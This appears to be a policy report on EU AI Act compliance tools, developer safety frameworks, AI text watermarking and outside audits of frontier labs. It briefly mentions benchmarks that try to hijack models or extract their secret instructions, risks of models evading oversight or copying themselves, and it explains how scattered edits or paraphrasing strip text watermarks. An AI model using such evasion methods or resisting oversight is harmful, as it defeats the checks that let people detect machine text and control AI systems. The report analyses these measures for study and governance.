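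COMPL-AI tests the behavior of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI built it. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) explains how the tool turns the Act's requirements into numerical scores. The steps below show this process for one requirement, resistance to attack.

1. **Principle.** The Act's recitals list general principles for AI, and COMPL-AI uses six of them. One is technical robustness and safety.
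2. **Technical requirement.** Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. For a language model, the researchers take this to mean resisting prompts that try to make it ignore its instructions.
3. **Benchmark.** A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. COMPL-AI uses two existing ones here, which try to hijack the model, extract its secret instructions or make it break simple rules.
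4. **Score.** Each benchmark gives a result from 0 to 1. COMPL-AI averages the benchmarks for each requirement, then the requirements for each principle, and finally the principles.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.77 for resistance to attack and 0.90 for robustness to things like spelling errors, so its score for the whole principle was about 0.83. One of the six principles, human oversight, had no test because it concerns how people use a system.

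The researchers tested 12 models in 2024, and none had a perfect score. The table compares the model with the highest overall score and one of the two with the lowest.

| Principle | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Privacy and data governance | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Transparency | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0.68 | 0.64 |
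| Social and environmental well-being | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Overall | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Small models were generally much easier to confuse or attack, and every model did poorly on fairness. The overall score hides some of these weaknesses. Mistral-7B scored 0.72 overall but only 0.27 for resistance to attack.

The privacy scores are high mainly because the tests were weak. They checked whether a model could repeat particular books or personal details, but it was unclear whether the model had seen them in training. By contrast, every model scored zero for marking its text as machine-made, which lowered GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score from about 0.95 to 0.71.

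### Why a score is not legal conformity

The Act sets no pass mark, so nobody can say whether a score of 0.83 is enough. Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force. They found no adequate way to test some duties, such as explaining a model's output. They also tested models in isolation, whereas the high-risk duties apply to a whole system. A hiring tool built on a high-scoring model could still reject people unfairly because of instructions the tool's maker added.

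Another difficulty is that COMPL-AI gives models that are better at general knowledge and coding a higher score for informing users about their capabilities and limits. But that duty is about disclosure, so whether a model meets it depends on how honestly it is described, not on how capable it is.

A newer tool based on the Act can treat ability in the opposite way. The Systemic Risk Index, which Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) present in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, rates models on four risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. Its users can choose to mark a model down for being capable, since a capable model can do more damage. If *s* is the safety score, *c* the model's capability score (both out of 100) and *w* the weight on capability, the rating is

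*s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 if *w* is 0, but about 57 if *w* is 0.5. Both tools' choices are defensible for their own purposes, but greater capability can raise a model's score on one and lower it on the other, so neither score alone can establish compliance with the Act.

Marketing tends to omit these qualifications. LatticeFlow AI's *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance* advertises COMPL-AI as a free way to evaluate whether generative AI models comply with the regulation. After the company used it to test two small DeepSeek models, eeNews Europe published the headline "LatticeFlow AI finds EU AI Act compliance gaps in DeepSeek models".

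COMPL-AI has changed a good deal since 2024. According to the project's page, by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, its developers are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy and adding tests for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Tests for copyright and personal data are missing from the current list. Some of the remaining tests now work differently, so the old and new scores are not comparable. A provider that wants to show progress since 2024 would have to test its old model again.

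### Tests that engineers run anyway

The new version of COMPL-AI and the Systemic Risk Index both use Inspect, a general program from the UK's AI Security Institute for testing AI models. Inspect does not depend on the AI Act. An engineer chooses a model and a set of tasks, runs the tasks, and can then read the log to see which answers were wrong. COMPL-AI adds a selection of tests and links each one to the law.

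Engineers often find the log more useful than the score because it shows what to fix. The log also gives a firm a reason to test before any compliance date, since a failure found early costs less than one found by a customer. This is the private benefit *b* in the decision rule.

When developers choose which test results to publish, though, they mostly publish results from tests of ability. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public documents from five leading developers. All five reported results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but only two reported results on BBQ, a test of social bias. The researchers then sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the risks named in the EU's code of practice. On average, 93 percent of the relevant questions concerned false information or unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight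 or copy itself.

None of the six benchmarks was meant to test those abilities, which makes the zero less surprising. The researchers also left out at least one specialised test, for biological risks, that two of the developers had used. Their result is a good reason not to rely on popular benchmarks alone, but it does not show that developers never test for such risks.

Even on a well-chosen test, an average can hide a model's worst responses. Emmerson and colleagues reworded harmful requests and placed them in realistic work settings. When they counted each model's worst response to a request instead of its average response, the scores of 18 models fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Of 21 surveyed people who tried the index, 20 said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not cover.

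*Governance-as-Code* (2026) provides the best evidence that testing a system can reveal more than its paperwork. It turned the Act's technical duties into 43 criteria that a computer can check. The software found the same 12 problems as a manual expert audit in two systems, a customer chatbot and a program that writes advertising copy. None of the 12 were recorded in the systems' existing documents. Auditing the chatbot took 18 hours of work with the software, compared with 72 manually.

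Descriptions of beauty products differed between demographic groups, and nobody had tested for this. The advertising copy also had no machine-readable mark to show that AI had written it, even though the documentation described the program as generative AI. These are problems that an engineer can fix and then test again. However, two systems are too few to show how well the method works in general, and the documents had not been written to find faults.

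### Paid governance platforms

Tao and colleagues note that paying a checker's provider usually buys a separate service, such as legal advice or a governance platform, rather than a better checker. A governance platform typically keeps a list of a company's AI systems, assigns each duty to a member of staff, stores test results and approvals, and helps write the technical file.

Openlayer's *EU AI Act technical documentation requirements* (2026), a vendor's guide from April, uses the compliance date as part of its sales pitch. It promises to explain "when your compliance clock runs out". Three months after the guide came out, the EU moved the date for hiring tools. But the guide also offers to automate documentation that no longer matches the product in use, which is a problem whatever the deadline. For example, if engineers retrain a CV-ranking tool, last year's bias test may no longer describe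 it.

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of whether these platforms make customers' products safer. The same consent platform could produce lawful or unlawful consent banners, which is a reason for caution. A governance platform can remind a firm that a bias test is due, but it may accept an empty or irrelevant file as proof of the test. A study could compare the test results stored in a platform with new tests of the same products.

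### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Some companies also buy certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. The standard requires an organisation to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor the results and keep improving. Certification is voluntary. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports that a certificate typically lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

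According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the certificate attests that the organisation has a documented and audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair". If the maker of the CV-ranking tool decided to accept the lower rankings for women, an auditor might still find nothing wrong with the process.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that certification does not establish compliance with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity. The paper contrasts the standard with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which guides an assessor through the technical properties of a single system. Those properties are closer to what a buyer of hiring software would want to know.

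A certificate may still help a firm in court. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes it as evidence of due care in a negligence suit. This gives firms a reason to get certified, but judges may also take the certificate as a sign of good faith, which is the risk Edelman described.

### Who checks the certifiers

National accreditation bodies assess whether certifiers are competent to audit. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published a separate standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements on AI to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because the market is new. *LAAF* (2026) dates the start of accredited certification to 2024 or 2025, so some of the first certificates may be older than these criteria.

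Accreditation is a useful check that the "HIPAA compliant" seals lacked. But the company usually chooses and pays its certifier, as it does with a SOC 2 report, and accrediting the certifier is not the same as rechecking the company. No published study seems to have retested a random sample of certified companies.

There is little other independent evidence of quality. *LAAF* calls the evidence on adoption thin. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research suggesting that the standard can improve how organisations govern AI, but better governance does not always lead to a safer product.

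In *TVS Sidekick* (2025), the British company TVS SCS UK describes introducing the standard for an AI assistant that its staff use. The company began by matching the requirements to management systems it already had, such as the one for information security. This approach saves work and suits the many AI risks that involve ordinary security, but it would be less suitable for a problem like biased rankings, which a security team may never have had to look for.

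## Dated duties on model developers: safety frameworks, content marking and outside audits

Companies that build AI into their products buy most of the checkers and certificates described above. Since August 2025, the few companies that develop the most capable models have had other duties. The last two dates in the table come from a voluntary agreement with the White House, so they are not legal deadlines.

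| Date | What begins | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose AI models | No EU fine in the first year |
| 1 January 2026 | California's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement against model providers; new systems must mark their output | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| 2 December 2026 | Older systems must mark their output too | The same |
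| 31 December 2026 | Six US companies have a safety team and an outside auditor | None |
| 31 January 2027 | The same companies have minimum standards for their safety controls | None |

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

Under the AI Act, a company that releases a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models already on sale on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of the largest models must also test them, reduce risks that could affect society as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

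A code of practice supplies the details. The Act called for it by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that sorts risks into levels according to what a model can do, such as help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model against these levels, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report. Every signatory must consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

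OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has the legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

The AI Office could not punish anyone for the first year of these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines. A duty and its enforcement usually start on the same day, so this gap gives researchers a chance to separate their effects. If developers made their main changes in 2025, the duty was probably enough. If they waited until 2026, they were probably responding to the threat of fines. Nobody seems to have made this comparison yet. The Office also seems to have published no fines, though four months is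 a short time for an investigation.

### California's rules on broken promises

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for assessing whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how much outsiders were involved.

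Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will have to rely on the office's yearly summaries.

SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own safety framework. It sets no level of safety that a model must reach. The threat of a penalty makes the law stronger than one that only requires a document, but it also gives developers' lawyers a reason to make the framework's promises weaker or vaguer.

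In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the dispute was partly about ambiguous wording in the framework. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether a developer broke its framework.

### Which commitments changed

Google's revision is the best example of a company adding to its framework. In September 2025, a month after the EU duties began, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments, where a dangerous model could do harm before any release. The EU duties may have prompted the manipulation threshold, since manipulation is one of the four risks in the EU code, but Google presented the change as a result of its own research.

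By contrast, OpenAI's April 2025 framework no longer tracked persuasion as a category that could hold up a release. OpenAI signed the EU code a few months later, so it had to assess manipulation for the AI Office regardless of what its own framework covered.

The April version also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Clauses like this allow one careless company to lower the standard for everyone. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office discussed such clauses with signatories of the code in July 2026 and said that a developer could invoke them only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. This is one of the few signs so far of a regulator limiting what a framework can permit.

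In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law, separate from its existing voluntary safety policy. It said that much of the framework reflected practices it had followed for years. The framework mostly rewords the earlier policy, but the wording now has legal force. Two months later, Anthropic revised the voluntary policy and dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. SB 53 did not prevent this change. Even when a developer weakens the framework that the law covers, it only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

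Independent graders have given developers low marks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on safety. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, OpenAI's rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind's from C− to C. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that is more capable than people. Those grades cover much more than the frameworks. The French non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks themselves in late 2025, and none scored above 35 percent. Both sets of grades predate the AI Office's power to fine, so they cannot measure any effect of enforcement.

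### How developers mark files and text

The duty to mark AI-generated content is more of an engineering task than writing a safety framework, because an outsider with the right tool can test for the mark. There are two main techniques for marking content.

The first is a signed note in a file's metadata, the hidden information stored with a picture or recording. The usual standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that wrote it. The AI company's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file, signs it with a secret key and stores the result in the file. Anyone can then check the signature with a public key. A valid note is hard to forge, but uploads, resizing, screenshots and changes of format can strip or break it, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

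The second technique is a watermark in the content itself. For an image, software changes the pixels slightly in a pattern that people can't see. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the metadata, so the watermark often survives.

A watermark in text has to go into the choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and the model normally uses a random number to choose. A watermarked model calculates that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. The result looks just as random to a reader, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation for each word and check whether the choices match it more often than they would by chance.

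This also explains why the mark will be weak in mathematics, computer code and lists of facts. These contain many places with only one sensible continuation, such as after "2 + 2 =", so there is no choice for the key to influence.

Some users complained that the mark must make the writing worse. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method. When Google tested the method on part of its live traffic, users gave marked and unmarked answers similar ratings. According to Uuk, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 150 words, which is longer than many emails and most social media posts.

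### What they shipped for December

Systems that went on sale in the EU from 2 August 2026 had to mark their output from the start, while older ones had until 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent began on the same day, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of turnover.

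This duty has its own code of practice, separate from the one for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed it by 18 November, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI and the image company Midjourney had not signed the code. The total is a poor measure of engineering work, since it includes the National Bank of Romania and many small marketing agencies that signed only the section for organisations that use AI.

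The best evidence that the law caused the work is OpenAI's decision to turn on text watermarking by default only where the law applied. OpenAI had begun attaching metadata to images in 2024 and added watermarks to them in May 2026, before any EU date required either. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes the plan for text that OpenAI announced on 5 October. ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, would mark eligible text for users in the EU within weeks, but OpenAI would not make this a global default. Business customers who build on its models can switch the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

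Anthropic said in August that it was adding watermarks to comply with the AI Act and would extend them to older models over the following months. By 3 December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. The watermarks apply worldwide because Anthropic had no lasting way to limit them by region. Six of the older models, but none of the newest, come with a warning that the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. The difference may be due to haste, or it may be harder to add a watermark to a finished model.

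Mistral published its method, *Keyrings and TextOrca*, on 2 December itself. The company reports that its detector catches 91 to 95 percent of marked text while wrongly flagging one unmarked text in a thousand, and it supplies computer-checked proofs of the method. The software adds the mark as it picks each word. Mistral lets people download some of its models, and anyone who runs one controls that step and can leave the mark out.

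These deadlines therefore produced working software. The evidence that a single deadline can do this is stronger for content marking than for safety frameworks, partly because the duty is narrower and partly because the large developers already had research to build on.

### Whether the marks survive editing

OpenAI's own tests used a detector set to allow false positives on about 1 percent of unmarked text. It caught about 80 percent of marked psychology passages with 200 tokens and 95 percent of those with 400. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17 percent.

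A simplified model shows why that collapse happens even though three-quarters of the words are still there. Suppose the key gives each token a pass or a fail, and unmarked text passes half the time while marked text passes 60 percent of the time. On average, *n* unmarked tokens produce *n*/2 passes, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. To keep false alarms near 1 percent, the detector therefore needs at least 117 passes out of 200, or 224 out of 400.

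Suppose the key classifies each token based on that token and the four before it. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, a classification survives only when all five tokens are unchanged, which happens 0.75⁵ of the time, or about 24 percent. If the editor instead rewrites one continuous quarter of the text, nearly all the classifications in the rest survive.

| Length | Unedited | One quarter rewritten as a block | A quarter of the tokens replaced at random |
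|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 69% caught | 42% | 5% |
| 400 tokens | 95% caught | 74% | 8% |

The figures are invented and OpenAI's method may differ, but they show that light edits throughout a text damage the mark far more than a heavy edit in one place. People usually make light edits throughout. Translating the text or having another AI model paraphrase it would remove even more of the mark.

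False alarms matter too. If a newspaper checked 1,000 readers' letters of 200 tokens each, and a marked model had written ten of them, a detector with OpenAI's rates would catch eight of the ten and also flag about ten letters that people wrote. A mark also doesn't prove authorship. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the case of a press officer who uses Claude to tidy up or translate a press release. According to Anthropic, light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words to detect, but a translation carries the full mark because Claude chose every word.

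Outsiders can't easily check any of these figures. Both companies let the public check files, but they limit the text detectors to approved users such as researchers. Anthropic also gives access to regulators, journalists and some businesses. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains why developers have good reasons to keep tight control of the detectors and keys. Someone with unlimited access could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared, and a careless user could accuse an honest student of cheating. But these restrictions mean that the published detection rates come from the companies that have to comply.

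In a study published in May, the European Commission (2026) called existing marking techniques promising. It rated them partly on how easily people can verify a mark and on whether one detector could work across providers. Current products do poorly on both because each company's detector recognises only that company's text. A regulator could at least have an independent laboratory test whether several developers' marks can still be detected after people edit the text in ordinary ways, then publish the results.

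Even a reliable mark helps only if people see it. Uuk reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge told Politico that providers will have to work with online platforms to display the marks. Nobody yet has good evidence that marking has made people harder to deceive. People determined to deceive can paraphrase marked text or use a model that doesn't mark its output.

### Auditors before standards

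On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, were the signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The commitments were voluntary and had no dates. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

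The government's task force was sterner when it began work in October. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December the White House published dates it had agreed with the companies. The table is based on *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

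| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

The companies thus have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against rules that somebody else wrote, but an AI auditor who signs a contract in December may not know what the developer has promised to do, how many hours the work will take or what would count as a failure. A developer that has already chosen its auditor could also write standards that it knows it will pass.

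Bringing in an auditor before agreeing on the standards may help, because the auditor can object to a weak draft. But this works only if the contract gives the auditor the right to see drafts and publish its objections. Otherwise it would be better to agree on the standards first.

The companies can meet the first date by signing a contract, because the Accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. They had 28 days from the announcement, including Christmas, to sign one. A few may already have been negotiating, but any company that wasn't had little time to compare auditors. None of the six seems to have announced its auditor or the contract terms. Nobody can judge the quality of these audits until the companies disclose those details and at least one audit is finished.

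### What an outside auditor would need

The auditor's incentives look worse here than in most of the earlier cases. In the inequality for auditors, *v* is the future business an auditor loses by reporting bad results. A firm that specialises in auditing the Accord's signatories has six possible clients, so it could lose a sixth of its market by offending one, and more if the others hear about it.

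Existing tests of AI models show how much the terms of an outside audit matter. METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do, doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on them for access. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication.

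*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recommends making AI auditors more independent through a national body to accredit and supervise them, and legal protection for those who investigate without the company's invitation. The body could also assign auditors and pay them from a levy, which would remove the developer's power to choose, as the experiment in Gujarat did. With only six companies and a handful of capable auditors, random assignment might send a firm to examine something it doesn't understand, so the body would probably need to choose from a shortlist.

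*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors learn too little if they can only send a model questions and read its answers. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be trained to refuse. An auditor who can retrain a copy of the model can remove the refusals and find out. The paper also recommends access to training records, internal test results and staff.

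Developers object that this much access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. The risk is real, since a stolen model could end up with no safeguards. Auditors could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and computers, though the developer could then watch what they test.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, and a large group of colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. They propose four levels of assurance so that a buyer or regulator can tell how much an audit proves. The lowest roughly matches the best current practice, in which an auditor spends a limited time on a system and takes much of the company's information on trust. At the highest, which would require methods that don't yet exist, an auditor could rule out deliberate deception by the company. Rival countries might need that level of assurance before they relied on a treaty.

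The Accord doesn't specify a level of audit, so a contract signed by 31 December could cover a week of querying one model or a year of work inside the company, and either would count as hiring an auditor.
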